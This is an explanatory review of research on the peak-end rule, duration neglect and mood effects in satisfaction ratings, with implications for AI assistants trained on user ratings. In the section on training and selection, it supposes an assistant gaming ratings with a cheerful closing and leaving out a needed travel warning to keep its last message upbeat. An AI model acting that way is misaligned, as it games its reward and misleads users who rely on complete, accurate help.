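# Peak-end effects and mood in satisfaction ratings, and the incentive for AI assistants to end on a high note

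## What does a rating given after an experience measure?

The peak-end rule is a claim in psychology that people's judgment of a past experience is close to the average of how they felt at its most intense moment and at its end, and that its length hardly matters. Researchers also study whether people's mood when they answer shifts their rating. Both topics matter to anyone who reads satisfaction scores, and lately to the makers of AI assistants in particular, because these companies train and select their systems partly on users' ratings.

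Suppose someone spends forty minutes planning a trip with a chatbot. Some answers repeat earlier ones, one has the wrong date, and the user has to correct the plan twice before it is usable. The chatbot's last message warmly thanks the user for their patience and wishes them a good journey. Then a box appears for a score from 0 to 10. The user's score might reflect the whole conversation, the finished plan, the goodbye, or the user's mood when the box appears.

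The timing in this example is common. In *CharacterFlywheel*, a report on Meta's social chatbots, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that users typically give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, alongside phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night". The thumbs-up is attached to a single message, but it may well reflect the user's opinion of everything before it.

### Momentary and retrospective ratings

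A momentary rating is a report of how an experience feels while it is happening. A retrospective rating is a single judgment of the whole experience, made after it has ended. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, collected both from the same people. Participants watched short film clips and moved a sliding knob to show how good or bad they felt, while a computer recorded the knob's position every second. After each clip, they marked a 100-millimetre line to show how much pleasure or discomfort the film had given them overall. Most of the research on retrospective ratings is about how the overall rating depends on the momentary ones.

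*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) is the source of the two terms used here. Experienced utility is how good or bad an experience is moment by moment, added up over its duration. (The paper calls this sum "total utility" and uses "experienced utility" for the wider family of concepts.) Remembered utility is how good or bad people later judge the experience to have been. A satisfaction score reports remembered utility, so using it to measure experienced utility assumes that the two agree.

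Kahneman and his co-authors justify adding the moments up, rather than combining them in some other way, by deriving the sum from a few conditions. Two of these conditions yield the principle that matters most here, temporal monotonicity, which holds that adding pain can only make an episode worse and adding pleasure can only make it better. One condition is that attaching a neutral stretch to an episode leaves its total value unchanged. The other is that making any moment better never makes the whole worse. Attaching five neutral minutes to a painful episode therefore changes nothing, and making those minutes slightly painful cannot improve the whole.

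Adding up the momentary ratings also makes their order irrelevant. A kind remark in the third minute counts as much as an equally pleasant one in the fortieth. Earlier events may change how pleasant a remark feels, but *Back to Bentham?* argues that the momentary ratings should already reflect this. If a long frustration makes a kind goodbye feel better, the user will rate the goodbye higher as it happens. The sum will include that difference but give the goodbye no extra weight for coming last.

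### The peak-end rule

People's actual judgments do contain something like that bonus. In its simple form the peak-end rule is

rating = (peak + end) / 2

where the peak is the most intense momentary rating in the episode and the end is the momentary rating at or near its close. A more general version lets the two moments count unequally:

rating = w × peak + (1 − w) × end, with w between 0 and 1.

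Setting w to one half gives the simple form. Neither formula includes duration. This matches a finding psychologists call duration neglect: the length of an experience has little or no effect of its own on the retrospective rating. A long ordeal can still get a worse rating, because it often grows more painful as it goes on, which raises the pain at its peak and end.

The peak-end rule came out of a study of hypothetical discomfort. Varey and Kahneman (1992) showed participants series of discomfort ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, that another person had supposedly given every five minutes during an unpleasant episode, such as standing in an awkward position or listening to loud drilling. The episodes lasted 15 to 35 minutes, and participants judged how bad each had been overall. They reliably judged the series 2-5-8-4 less aversive than 2-5-8, even though it only adds five minutes of discomfort.

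| Discomfort series | Length | Total discomfort | Average discomfort | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-5-8 | 15 minutes | 15 | 5 | 8 |
| 2-5-8-4 | 20 minutes | 19 | 4.75 | 6 |

Total discomfort rises from 15 to 19, so anyone who added up the moments would call the longer episode worse. But the peak-end score falls from 8 to 6, because the peak stays at 8 while the end drops from 8 to 4. The longer episode scores lower whenever the end has any weight, because in the general formula the short series scores 8 whatever w is, and the long one scores 4 + 4w.

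This pair of series refutes the idea that people add up the moments, but it does not show that the peak and the end determine the judgment. The longer series also has a slightly lower average and ends on an improving trend, and the trend is a serious rival explanation. In *Combining Experiences Over Time*, Ariely (1998) exposed volunteers to painful heat and pressure and found that their judgments depended mainly on the final intensity and on the direction of change during the second half. The better evidence for the peak-end rule comes from the whole set of series. When Fredrickson and Kahneman reanalysed the published data, an unweighted combination of peak and end accounted for 94% of the variance in the judgments. Adding duration explained a further 3%, a small but statistically significant contribution.

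A figure of 94% is very high for psychology, and the design helps explain it. The participants had a few digits in front of them and nothing to remember or feel. The fit shows how people summarise a written record of someone else's discomfort, and the researchers found the formula in existing data. Later experiments tested whether it holds for experiences that people go through themselves. In the best known of these, *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), most participants chose to repeat the longer of two painful immersions in cold water, the one that ended a little less painfully.

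Ratings also depend on how people are asked. *Back to Bentham?* mentions unpublished experiments in which people who saw a long and a short profile of this kind side by side almost always chose the one with less pain. Most people broke temporal monotonicity only when they judged profiles one at a time. Satisfaction surveys nearly always ask for judgments one at a time. The trip planner scores this conversation without being able to compare it with an otherwise identical one that lacks the goodbye.

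An ending effect is also more specific than a recency effect, which is extra weight given to whatever came last, regardless of how pleasant or intense it was. Fredrickson tested the difference in 1991 by having participants talk with a new acquaintance over three half-hour sessions. Some believed the relationship would end that day, and others expected to meet again. Among those who thought it was over, opinions of the whole relationship closely followed how they had felt during the final conversation. There was no such link among those who expected to meet again, though the final conversation was just as recent. If the result carries over to chatbots, a goodbye should affect a user's rating more when the user sees it as final than when they plan to continue the next day.

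No choice of weights will make the formula fully fit the trip-planning case. Kahneman and colleagues pointed out in 1997 that the experiments behind the rule used short episodes with passive participants, and that no episode mixed pleasant and unpleasant moments. A conversation with an assistant is often long, the user does half the work, and annoyance and satisfaction alternate. The formula does not specify whether the peak of such a conversation is its most irritating or most gratifying moment.

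### Three routes from a closing to a rating

A warm goodbye can raise a rating in three different ways, and much of the disagreement over endings and mood is about which of them is responsible.

A pleasant goodbye may improve the experience, because it is part of the conversation and the user enjoys it. If it makes the conversation slightly better, a slightly higher rating is accurate.

The goodbye may also receive too much weight when the user sums the conversation up. An example with invented numbers shows how it can raise a rating by more than it improves the conversation. Suppose the user rated six stretches of the conversation as they happened, on a scale where 10 is best, at 4, 4, 6, 4, 4 and 4, and then rated the goodbye at 6. The goodbye raises the average of these ratings by about a quarter of a point, from 4.33 to 4.57. Even this is generous, since it counts a few seconds of good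 wishes as much as several minutes of planning. The peak-end score rises more, from 5 to 6, because the goodbye makes up half of that score but only one seventh of the average.

Or the goodbye may lift the user's mood, and the user may answer the question based on that mood without reviewing the conversation much. According to the mood-as-information theory, people treat their current feeling as evidence about the thing they are judging, and they can misattribute the feeling to something that did not cause it. Someone cheered by the good wishes might take the cheerfulness as a sign that the itinerary is sound.

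Experiments can in principle distinguish these routes, because each should produce different results. If a good mood raises ratings, a pleasant event unrelated to the assistant should raise them too. Psychologists test this with a mood induction, which puts people in a good or bad mood before they make a judgment, or with an affective prime, a brief pleasant or unpleasant cue that comes just before the judgment and is unrelated to the thing judged. A smiling face printed on the rating form would be an affective prime, but the assistant's goodbye would not, because it is part of the conversation being rated. An effect of mood should also fade as the mood does, whereas an overweighted ending should still affect a rating given the next day if the user remembers it.

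Ordinary survey data rarely allow this separation. In *The signal is the ceiling*, Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) studied about 10,000 post-game surveys from fans of five Major League Baseball teams. Each fan rated the overall experience from 0 to 10 and wrote comments. When a language model predicted the ratings from the comments alone, most of its large errors were too low, and they clustered among fans who complained about queues, parking or exits but still gave a high rating. The researchers suggest that comments record particular incidents, while the rating reflects peaks, endings and the fan's current feeling, such as happiness after a win. They concede that their data cannot rule out other causes. For example, language models may interpret complaints too harshly, or fans may be generous about an event they chose to attend.

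The complaints about exits don't fit well with a literal reading of the peak-end rule. Leaving the ballpark is close to the last thing that happens, so if the end carries half the weight, a bad exit should lower the score. High scores despite bad exits fit better with a lingering good mood, or with fans feeling that the experience ended with the game.

A goodbye that makes the conversation more pleasant can raise the score without changing the travel plan. Even though the conversation did improve, the score can then mislead a company that uses it to measure how good the plan was.

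### From ratings to the behaviour of assistants

User ratings influence AI assistants through training and selection. In training, developers commonly build a reward model, which predicts human approval, and then adjust the assistant so that its responses score higher on it. Lambert (2025) sets out the stages of this method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In selection, developers compare candidate versions by their ratings and release one that does well. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a training signal for an update to GPT-4o, and it also looks at such ratings when it tests a candidate on a small number of users before launch. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used one reward model, which predicts whether a user will react to a message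 with a heart, both to train models and to screen candidates.

Either process favours whatever raises the score, by any of the three routes. Reward hacking means raising a measured score in ways that do not serve the score's purpose. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the measured reward goes up while performance on the true objective gets worse. A friendly goodbye after a mediocre plan might meet only the looser definition, since it does not make the plan worse. It would meet the stricter one if training for pleasant endings made the plan worse, or if the assistant left out a needed warning about a tight connection to keep the last message cheerful.

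## Do experiments show that peaks and endings dominate later judgments?

In experiments, the peak and the end of an experience predict people's later judgments of it fairly well, and a milder ending can make people remember a painful procedure as less unpleasant. But "dominate" is too strong a word for most of the results. The peak usually predicted judgments better than the end did, and in a randomized trial with 682 patients, a gentler ending changed the average rating by only half a point out of ten.

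### Film clips

To test for duration neglect, Fredrickson and Kahneman used film clips with no plot, which they could lengthen without changing the content. Pleasant clips showed scenes such as penguins diving off a glacier or waves breaking on a beach, and aversive clips showed scenes such as an amputation or the aftermath of the Hiroshima bombing. The long versions averaged about a minute and a half, and the short versions were roughly the first third of the long ones. Each of the 32 students in the first experiment rated six pleasant and six aversive test clips, half of them short and half long.

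The students' sliding knob covered a scale from −7 to +7. The researchers took the most extreme reading during a clip as its peak and the average of the last ten seconds as its end. They then calculated, for each student separately, how closely the overall ratings followed each of these measures. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they are unrelated. These are the averages across students:

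| Predictor of the overall rating | Pleasant clips | Aversive clips |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | .77 | .76 |
| End | .70 | .66 |
| Peak and end combined | .78 | .69 |
| Duration | .13 | .25 |
| End, holding the peak constant | .25 | .04 |
| Duration, holding peak and end constant | .06 | −.02 |

Tripling the length of a clip did not change the overall ratings much. On the 100-point line, pleasure rose from 50 for short clips to 53 for long ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Discomfort rose from 55 to 65, a real effect, but the students' momentary ratings also got worse as the aversive clips went on. After the researchers accounted for the peak and the end, duration had no detectable effect. The students had noticed the difference in length, and estimated that the long clips lasted about twice as long as the short ones.

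Ratings of one pleasant clip, which showed waves, seem to have violated temporal monotonicity, because more than a minute of extra mild pleasure apparently lowered the overall rating. The students' momentary ratings stayed positive to the end of the long version, although their enjoyment faded. Yet those who saw the long version gave it 45 overall, while those who saw the short version gave it 51. Only 16 people saw each version, though, so a six-point gap for a single clip is weak evidence.

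The experiment provides better evidence about duration than about endings. In the aversive clips, discomfort tended to climb until the film stopped, so the peak and the end were often nearly the same (they correlated at .91) and their effects are hard to separate. When the researchers held the peak constant, the end added nothing detectable for aversive clips and a modest amount for pleasant ones. For aversive clips, the peak alone predicted later judgments slightly better than the peak and end combined.

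A second experiment, with 96 other students, addressed the concern that people might read "how much discomfort did you experience?" as a question about the worst moment. These students ranked the clips and gave no ratings. Their rankings were to help the researchers assemble one videotape that would be as pleasant as possible for future viewers and another that would keep unpleasantness to a minimum. Half of the students knew about the ranking before they watched, and half learned of it only afterwards.

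Duration again had little effect. For aversive clips, its correlation with the rankings was .24 among students who knew about the task in advance and .12 among those who ranked from memory, a difference that fell just short of conventional statistical significance. The delay also changed which pleasant clips people preferred. The clip of a puppy playing with a flower moved up in the rankings, and the clip of waves moved down. Fredrickson and Kahneman suspect that people who judge from memory are partly judging the idea of a film, and that a puppy is a more attractive idea than a beach, even if the beach was nicer to watch.

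In *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"*, Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein (2000) disagree about whether these rankings show duration neglect in people's choices, as opposed to their ratings. Ariely and Loewenstein argue that the students may have expected the researchers to decide how long each clip would run on the final tape, in which case ignoring duration was sensible. Kahneman calls this a strained reading, because the instructions said that the tape would contain clips the students had just seen, and the students did not know that other versions existed. Kahneman's argument seems stronger, but ranking clips for future viewers still differs considerably from making a choice about one's own pain.

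### Cold water

In the cold-water experiment, people did choose for themselves. Kahneman and colleagues recruited 32 male students, who each held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the other trial, they held the other hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds and then kept it there for 30 more, while concealed equipment gradually warmed the water to about 15 °C. Half of them did the short trial first. The experimenter did not mention any difference between the trials. She told the students to expect a third immersion and let them choose which of the first two to repeat. (There was no third immersion.)

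The one-degree change reduced discomfort by an average of 2.65 points on a 0-to-14 meter during the extra half minute, though most people still felt clear discomfort. Of the 32 students, 22 chose to repeat the long trial, although under temporal monotonicity none should have.

The students' individual readings provide a sharper test. For 21 of them, discomfort fell by at least two points at the end of the long trial, on average from 8.5 to 4.4. If we treat the reading at 60 seconds as the peak, their peak-end score is 8.5 for the short trial and about 6.5 for the long one. The rule therefore predicts that they would prefer the long trial, and 17 of the 21 did. The other 11 felt little or no improvement, so the two trials should have seemed about equally bad to them. Six chose the short trial and five the long. The groups are small, but both results fit the rule's predictions.

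Reporting discomfort continuously might have drawn the students' attention to the worst and last moments, so the researchers repeated the experiment without the meter. This time, 24 of 37 new participants chose the long trial. That result is only suggestive by itself, because a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in ten if people chose by tossing a coin. Across both experiments, 46 of 69 people chose the long trial, and coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven less than one time in a hundred.

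After choosing, the students compared the two trials. On average, they said that the long one had caused less discomfort overall and had been easier to cope with. They also tended to judge correctly which had lasted longer, and Kahneman and colleagues conclude that people had this information but did not use it. The correlations support this conclusion, since the students' choices closely followed which trial they remembered as less uncomfortable (.80) but had little to do with which they thought was longer (.16). Still, only 17 of the 32 students knew that the long trial had lasted longer. Six believed it had been the shorter one, and nine reported no difference. The idea that people ignored a duration they knew therefore explains the choices of those 17 better than the choices of the other 15.

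Some other explanations for the preference for the long trial don't fit. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman and colleagues report that the students felt more relief after the short trial, so a pleasant aftermath cannot explain it. Nobody described the last 30 seconds of the long trial as enjoyable. The students also didn't seem to want a test of endurance, since they all pulled their hand out as soon as they could.

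Schreiber and Kahneman found the same preference with unpleasant noise. One sound lasted ten seconds at 78 decibels, and another was the same but had four more seconds at 66 decibels. Listeners preferred to hear the longer one again, and the pattern persisted over ten choices between pairs of sounds.

These choices are among the most striking results in the field, but choosing the longer trial does not in itself demonstrate duration neglect, as Ariely and colleagues agree. A student could count the extra 30 seconds against the long trial and still choose it because the better ending mattered more. The trend and the average also improved along with the ending, as in the written series 2-5-8-4.

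### Colonoscopies

Kahneman and colleagues thought the cold-water result might have a medical use, but they also saw a problem with asking patients to consent to extra discomfort for the sake of a better memory. Researchers examined the question in two hospital studies of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera.

In the earlier study, *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments* (1996), Redelmeier and Kahneman did not change the procedure. They asked patients to report their pain every minute and later to judge the total amount. Shadmehr (2013), in a blog post about the research, gives the numbers: 154 patients had a colonoscopy, and another 133 had lithotripsy, a treatment that breaks up hardened masses such as kidney stones. The colonoscopies lasted from 4 to 67 minutes. (An earlier report on 101 patients gives a range of 4 to 69 minutes.)

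Among colonoscopy patients, remembered pain correlated at about .6 with peak pain and about .4 with final pain. Kahneman and colleagues report a correlation of .67 with the average of the two but only .03 with duration, so patients who had long examinations remembered hardly any more pain than those who had short ones. The peak-end average therefore accounts for about 45% of the variation in remembered pain (.67 squared), less than half of the 94% in the study where people judged written series of numbers.

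The same pattern appeared in both procedures, although colonoscopy hurt more at the start and lithotripsy hurt more at the end. Some patients rated their pain again after six months or a year, and Shadmehr reports that the peak and the end predicted these later ratings about as well as the first ones. A passing mood on the day of the procedure could hardly have affected the later ratings directly. But patients may have partly remembered their first rating, in which case whatever influenced it would also have influenced the second.

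Some patients may choose high numbers for everything. They would report a high peak, a high end and a high total, so the measures would correlate even if the ending had no influence on memory. For 53 patients, however, an observer, rather than the patient, estimated the pain every minute. The observer's peak-end average still had a correlation of .71 with the patient's own later rating, which a habit of choosing high numbers cannot explain.

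Sedation is a more serious problem for the duration finding. Only 17% of the patients received no drugs, and some had taken a sedative that can distort the sense of time. Ariely and Loewenstein raise this objection in their joint comment with Kahneman. Kahneman replies that the patients' worst pain still averaged 7.7 out of 10, that a prompt every minute must have made it hard to lose track of time, and that duration had no apparent effect in the small group without drugs. All three agree that "total pain" is difficult to rate and that people normally answer "how painful was it?" by describing the worst moment. A patient who took the question that way would ignore duration without making a mistake.

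Even without these complications, the study could not show that a better ending makes patients remember an examination more favorably, because an examination that ends painfully may have been difficult in other ways too. Testing this required an experiment that changed only the ending.

In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) studied 682 outpatients at a Toronto hospital. For a random half of them, the doctor finished the examination and then left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This was uncomfortable but usually less painful than what came before. The doctors opened the envelope with the patient's assignment only once the instrument was fully inserted, so the assignment could not affect the earlier part of the procedure. The patients never learned which group they were in. After any drugs had worn off, they marked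 their total discomfort on a ten-centimetre line.

| | Standard ending | Extended ending |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pain (0–10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Duration | 26.8 minutes | 27.6 minutes |
| Remembered discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The gentler ending lowered the discomfort patients remembered by half a point, or about 10%. The peak-end rule predicts a similar drop of 0.45, from a score of 5.3 for the standard ending to 4.85 for the extended one, but the match is partly luck because patients used different scales for momentary pain and remembered discomfort. The patients also ranked the colonoscopy against other unpleasant experiences, such as a visit to the dentist or two days in bed with flu. Among those with the standard ending, 14% ranked it as the worst,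 compared with 8% of those with the extended ending.

Half a point is small compared with the differences between patients. The ratings in each group had a standard deviation of about 2.5, so the ending shifted them by roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. Many patients with the gentler ending remembered more discomfort than the average patient without it. The extended group had also reported slightly less pain at the start of the procedure, 3.4 compared with 3.7. That could be chance, but it may have contributed a little to their remembering less discomfort.

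The trial is good evidence that endings matter but poor evidence about duration, because the extended procedures lasted less than a minute longer on average. Average pain was also slightly lower in that group, so total pain over the whole procedure was about the same in both groups. Across all patients, Redelmeier and colleagues found that remembered discomfort correlated less with final pain (.33) than with peak pain (.44) or average pain (.56).

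The trial's main aim was to test whether better memories would bring more patients back for later examinations, but the evidence for this is weaker. Over a median of 5.3 years, 53% of the extended group and 48% of the standard group returned, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of ten percentage points, so it could easily have missed a real difference of five.

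An adjusted analysis gave a more favourable result. By chance, the extended group had fewer patients with reasons to come back. Only 41% had undergone a colonoscopy before, compared with 47% in the standard group, and more of them had normal results. After adjusting for previous colonoscopies, the reason for the examination and abnormal findings, Redelmeier and colleagues estimated that the extended ending raised the odds of returning by 41%. The data are reasonably compatible with increases from 2% to 96% (the 95% confidence interval). The researchers chose these three factors because the factors predicted return in the same data, which makes the estimate less convincing than one from an analysis planned in advance.

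Nearly all the difference came from patients who were otherwise unlikely to return. In that group, 43% came back after the extended ending and 32% after the standard one. Among those who already had strong reasons to return, the figures were 72% and 71%. A slightly better memory plausibly matters most to people with no pressing medical reason to repeat the examination, but the trial alone cannot establish this.

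This trial is more useful than the film and cold-water studies for understanding the effect of an AI assistant's goodbye. The doctors changed only the last few minutes of the examination, much as a company might add a friendly closing message to an otherwise unchanged service. The comparison is limited because the extended ending only made the pain milder, while a friendly message is meant to be pleasant.

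### Combining the studies

In the meta-analysis *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) statistically combined 174 effect sizes from many studies. They found an average correlation of .581 between the peak-end measure and retrospective ratings, with a 95% confidence interval from .487 to .661. The effect held under all the conditions they examined. The correlation between duration and ratings was essentially zero. The peak-end measure predicted ratings better than the beginning of the experience, its least intense moment or its trend did.

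A correlation of .581 is large by the standards of psychology. Knowing the worst and last moments of someone's experience makes our guess at their overall rating much better. Those moments account for about a third of the variation in ratings (.581 squared), and the rest could reflect other influences and inconsistency in how people answer.

A correlation between peak-end scores and ratings does not show that people ignore the rest of the experience. Even if patients weighted every minute equally, their ratings would still correlate with the peak-end score, because a procedure that hurts badly at its worst and at its end usually hurts in between as well. Alaybek and colleagues found that the plain average of all the moments predicted ratings about as well as the peak-end measure.

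The combined measure also doesn't separate the ending's contribution from the peak's. For the aversive film clips, the peak and end together predicted ratings well, but the end added almost nothing beyond the peak. A company that used .581 to measure how much its goodbyes matter would be including the peak's contribution too.

A correlation also doesn't show how many points a better ending adds. It describes how consistently two measures move together, which can be high even when a large change in one goes with a tiny change in the other. Estimating the gain requires an experiment that changes the ending, as the colonoscopy trial did.

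The near-zero result for duration shows only that length hardly predicted ratings in the studies analyzed. People may still care about length when they think of it. Ariely and colleagues, who disagree about much else, agree that duration influences judgments when something draws attention to it.

In research on well-being, Back (2025) found that the effects of peaks and ends depended on whether people gave a global judgment or answered a more specific question. The effects also depended on whether the researchers defined the peak and the end as single moments, days or weeks.

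## When does the peak-end rule fail to predict ratings?

The simplest alternative to the peak-end rule is that people judge an experience by the average of all its moments. In the meta-analysis by Alaybek and colleagues, this average predicted retrospective ratings about as well as the peak-end measure did. The average tends to predict ratings better in studies of holidays, whole days and other ordinary experiences, while the peak-end rule predicts best for short, intense and mostly unpleasant ones.

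A company gains much less from ending a conversation pleasantly if users average over the whole experience than if they follow the peak-end rule. With averaging, a pleasant closing raises the rating only in proportion to its length. Suppose a user would rate forty minutes with a chatbot at a steady 5 out of 10 and a ten-second goodbye at 10. The goodbye raises the average by about 0.02 points. Under a literal peak-end rule, it would double the score, because it would be both the peak and the end.

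### Why the two rules are hard to tell apart

The classic experiments show that people don't add up their discomfort, but people could still be averaging it, because the milder endings in the number series and the cold-water trial also lowered the average.

An added stretch lowers the average whenever it is milder than the average so far. It lowers the peak-end score whenever it is milder than the old ending. To separate the two rules, a researcher needs an addition that falls between those values, or a change in the order of the moments:

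| Discomfort series | Total | Average | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-5-8 | 15 | 5 | 8 |
| 2-5-8-4 | 19 | 4.75 | 6 |
| 2-5-8-6 | 21 | 5.25 | 7 |
| 8-5-2 | 15 | 5 | 5 |

If higher numbers are worse, someone who averages should find the series 2-5-8-6 worse than 2-5-8, while someone who follows the peak-end rule should find it better. Reversing 2-5-8 to 8-5-2 doesn't change the average but cuts the peak-end score from 8 to 5. It also turns a worsening trend into an improving one, so a difference in ratings between those two series could come from either the ending or the trend.

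In the colonoscopy trial, remembered discomfort was 0.5 points lower with the gentler ending, while average pain was only 0.2 points lower. If patients had simply averaged their pain, the two drops should have been closer, so the trial suggests that they gave the ending extra weight. This is only weak evidence, because the trial used different scales and its groups were slightly unequal.

The peak-end rule is harder to test in observational studies, because the peak, the end and the average usually rise and fall together. *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences* (Schäfer, Zimmermann and Sedlmeier, 2014) describes research by Rozin and colleagues, who had people rate the emotional intensity of music as it played. The intensity that listeners remembered correlated at .82 with the peak, .81 with the peak-end measure and .80 with the average, which is too close to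 show which predicts best. *Retrospective Evaluation of Sequential Events and the Influence of Preference-Dependent Working Memory* reports that Cojuharenco and Ryvkin showed the peak-end rule and the average can coincide if people differ from one another and their feelings persist from one moment to the next.

Asking about every part of an experience afterwards makes the overlap worse. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, surveyed 324 patients at a hospital in Xinjiang. Trust in the doctor correlated at .86 with ratings of the end of the visit, .84 with ratings of the process and .83 with ratings of its high points. The correlation with the end was the highest, but only slightly, and the patients answered all the questions in one sitting. Li and colleagues warn that a good general impression can influence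 all the answers in such a survey.

A better approach is to collect momentary ratings and put their average, peak and end into the same statistical model. The peak and the end should be singled out only if including them predicts the overall rating better than the average alone.

### Do endings count for more than other moments?

In experiments published in 2016, Stephanie Tully and Tom Meyvis reproduced results that look like an end effect, but found evidence that other processes were behind them. They concluded that a moment does not gain influence simply by coming last. NYU Stern's *Professor Tom Meyvis' research on memory and the "end effect"* quotes New York Magazine's summary that the effect may not be real. That goes slightly too far, because a good ending could still raise a rating for other reasons, for instance by raising the average.

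Back's finding about question wording comes from *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (2025), in which Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues asked 1,889 people in Germany and Poland how happy they felt, four or five times a day for four weeks. Afterwards, everyone rated how happy they were in general. Some participants also answered one of two narrower questions, assigned at random, about the past four weeks or about their average response during the study.

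The table shows each measure's weight when all three were in the model. A weight of .14 for the last moment means that, between two people with the same average and the same best moment, the one whose last reading was a standard deviation higher gave an overall rating about 0.14 standard deviations higher.

| What the question asked about | Average | Best moment | Last moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness in general | .52 | .13 | .14 |
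| Happiness over the past four weeks | .47 | .02 | .10 |
| Average response during the study | .67 | .01 | .04 |

The average was the strongest predictor in every row. For the general question, the best and last moments both had detectable effects, but adding them to the model raised the explained variation only from 45.7% to 48.1%. For the question about the past four weeks, only the last moment had a detectable effect. When people had to estimate their average response, neither moment had a detectable effect.

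Scharbert and colleagues also tested the best and last days, and the best and last weeks, in place of the best and last moments. Across all versions, 10 of the 18 effects were statistically significant, and the broader definitions usually gave larger effects. This is partly because the best week makes up about a quarter of a four-week average, so it is bound to resemble that average more than a single moment does.

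Even the small effect of the last moment is ambiguous. Scharbert and colleagues suggest that people who struggle to sum up four weeks may fall back on how they feel right now. If so, the last reading predicts their answer mainly because it captures their current mood, not because of how the four weeks ended.

Other field studies have also mostly found that the average matters most. Li and colleagues summarise two of them. Kemp and colleagues followed people on holidays of 2 to 16 days and found that the average across 24-hour periods best predicted how happy they remembered being, straight away and a month later. In a study of three national samples, Miron-Shatz found that an average weighted by duration best predicted how people rated a whole day, and that people largely ignored how the day had ended. In *Recalling Experiences*, Zygar-Hoffmann and Schönbrodt found that the mean also best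 described how satisfied people remembered being with their relationship, though it did only negligibly better than some other summary measures.

A few studies found that particular moments matter in addition to the average. *How was your day* (Neubauer et al., 2020) found that end-of-day ratings mostly agreed with the average of the momentary ones, with small biases towards the strongest and most recent negative feelings. Schäfer and colleagues had 54 students listen to 11 complete songs that they were not expected to know. The students' later judgments of how intense each song had been depended mainly on the average, but the peaks and the end also contributed substantially. Schäfer and colleagues think that listeners may keep a running average in which some moments count more than others, which would explain why both the average and the peak-end rule do fairly well in so many studies.

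### Good feelings and bad feelings

Many experiments on the peak-end rule used experiences that were either pleasant or unpleasant throughout. Ganzach and Yaor, whose 2019 research Scharbert and colleagues cite among the mixed findings, measured good and bad feelings separately. In their first study, people recruited mostly from student pools rated their days for five days and then rated the whole week. The second used evening telephone interviews from a national survey of American adults, 1,812 of whom Ganzach and Yaor included in the analysis. These people reported on seven days and then on the week. The weights for each study were:

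| Feelings over the week | Average day | Last day | Most intense day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good feelings, first study | .69 | .14 | .04 |
| Bad feelings, first study | .51 | .11 | .26 |
| Good feelings, American adults | .71 | .22 | .00 |
| Bad feelings, American adults | .63 | −.01 | .21 |

The last day influenced how people remembered their good feelings, and the worst day influenced how they remembered their bad ones. The differences between good and bad feelings could have been due to chance in the first study, but were clear in the much larger second study.

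Ganzach and Yaor attribute the pattern to memory. Bad experiences are memorable, so people can easily recall the worst one. Good experiences blur together, and people who cannot recall them well rely on the most recent one instead. This explanation fits a good deal of earlier research on memory, but neither study measured what participants remembered.

If the pattern holds for conversations with an assistant, a cheerful closing should do more to make the conversation seem pleasant than to make it seem less annoying. For example, a user whose travel plan had the wrong date would remember both the nice goodbye and the mistake.

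This inference calls for caution for two reasons. First, the strongest evidence concerns the last day of a week, which is very different from the last message of a chat. In Ganzach and Yaor's first study, the final moment of a day had no detectable effect on how people rated that day's good feelings. Second, satisfaction surveys usually have one scale from bad to good. When Ganzach and Yaor subtracted bad feelings from good ones to make such a scale, the last day still had a modest weight in both studies (.14 and .16). The worst day lowered the weekly rating in the first study but had a small effect in the opposite direction in the second.

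Mixed experiences also make it unclear which moment is the peak. Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019), in *From Experience to Memory*, showed 40 students a virtual-reality film of about 14 minutes in which the viewer is an android that two scientists have just brought to life. The scientists are delighted at first, but then one kills the other and unplugs the viewer. The students retold the story, rated their overall feeling from 1 (negative) to 9 (positive), and then rated each part of their own retelling.

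On average, the students rated their best part 7.3, their worst part 2.4 and the final part 3.8. The peak-end score is therefore about 5.5 if the best part is the peak and 3.1 if the worst part is. Their overall rating averaged 5.9, which is slightly positive, even though they "died" at the end. The best part explained 42% of the variation in these ratings and the average explained 29%. Neither the final part by itself nor the worst part had a statistically significant effect.

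The film is a useful counterexample to the idea that a bad ending must spoil an experience, since people can enjoy a thriller that ends badly. It is weak evidence for any other formula, because the sample was small and the students rated the parts from memory after giving their overall rating, which may have influenced the ratings of the parts.

### The worst moment and the end of a journey

Research on public transport comes closer to everyday customer satisfaction, and there the end of the experience predicted ratings much better. For *Which Moments Matter*, Bosch, Ihme and Bohmann (2026) recruited 349 passengers in Hamburg, Berlin and the small city of Tuttlingen, who recorded 2,576 trips during 2025, with an average length of 32 minutes. Every five minutes, a phone app asked the passengers to rate the journey on several five-point scales, such as from "unpleasant" to "pleasant". Afterwards,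 they answered similar questions about the whole trip.

Bosch and colleagues fitted a separate model for each rule and compared the models using the Akaike information criterion, which measures how well a model fits the data, with a penalty for complexity. Lower values are better.

| Predictor of overall satisfaction | Akaike information criterion |
|---|---|
| Worst moment and end | 3,330 |
| End alone | 3,509 |
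| Average | 3,768 |
| Worst moment alone | 3,858 |
| Most extreme moment and end | 3,920 |
| Duration | 5,844 |

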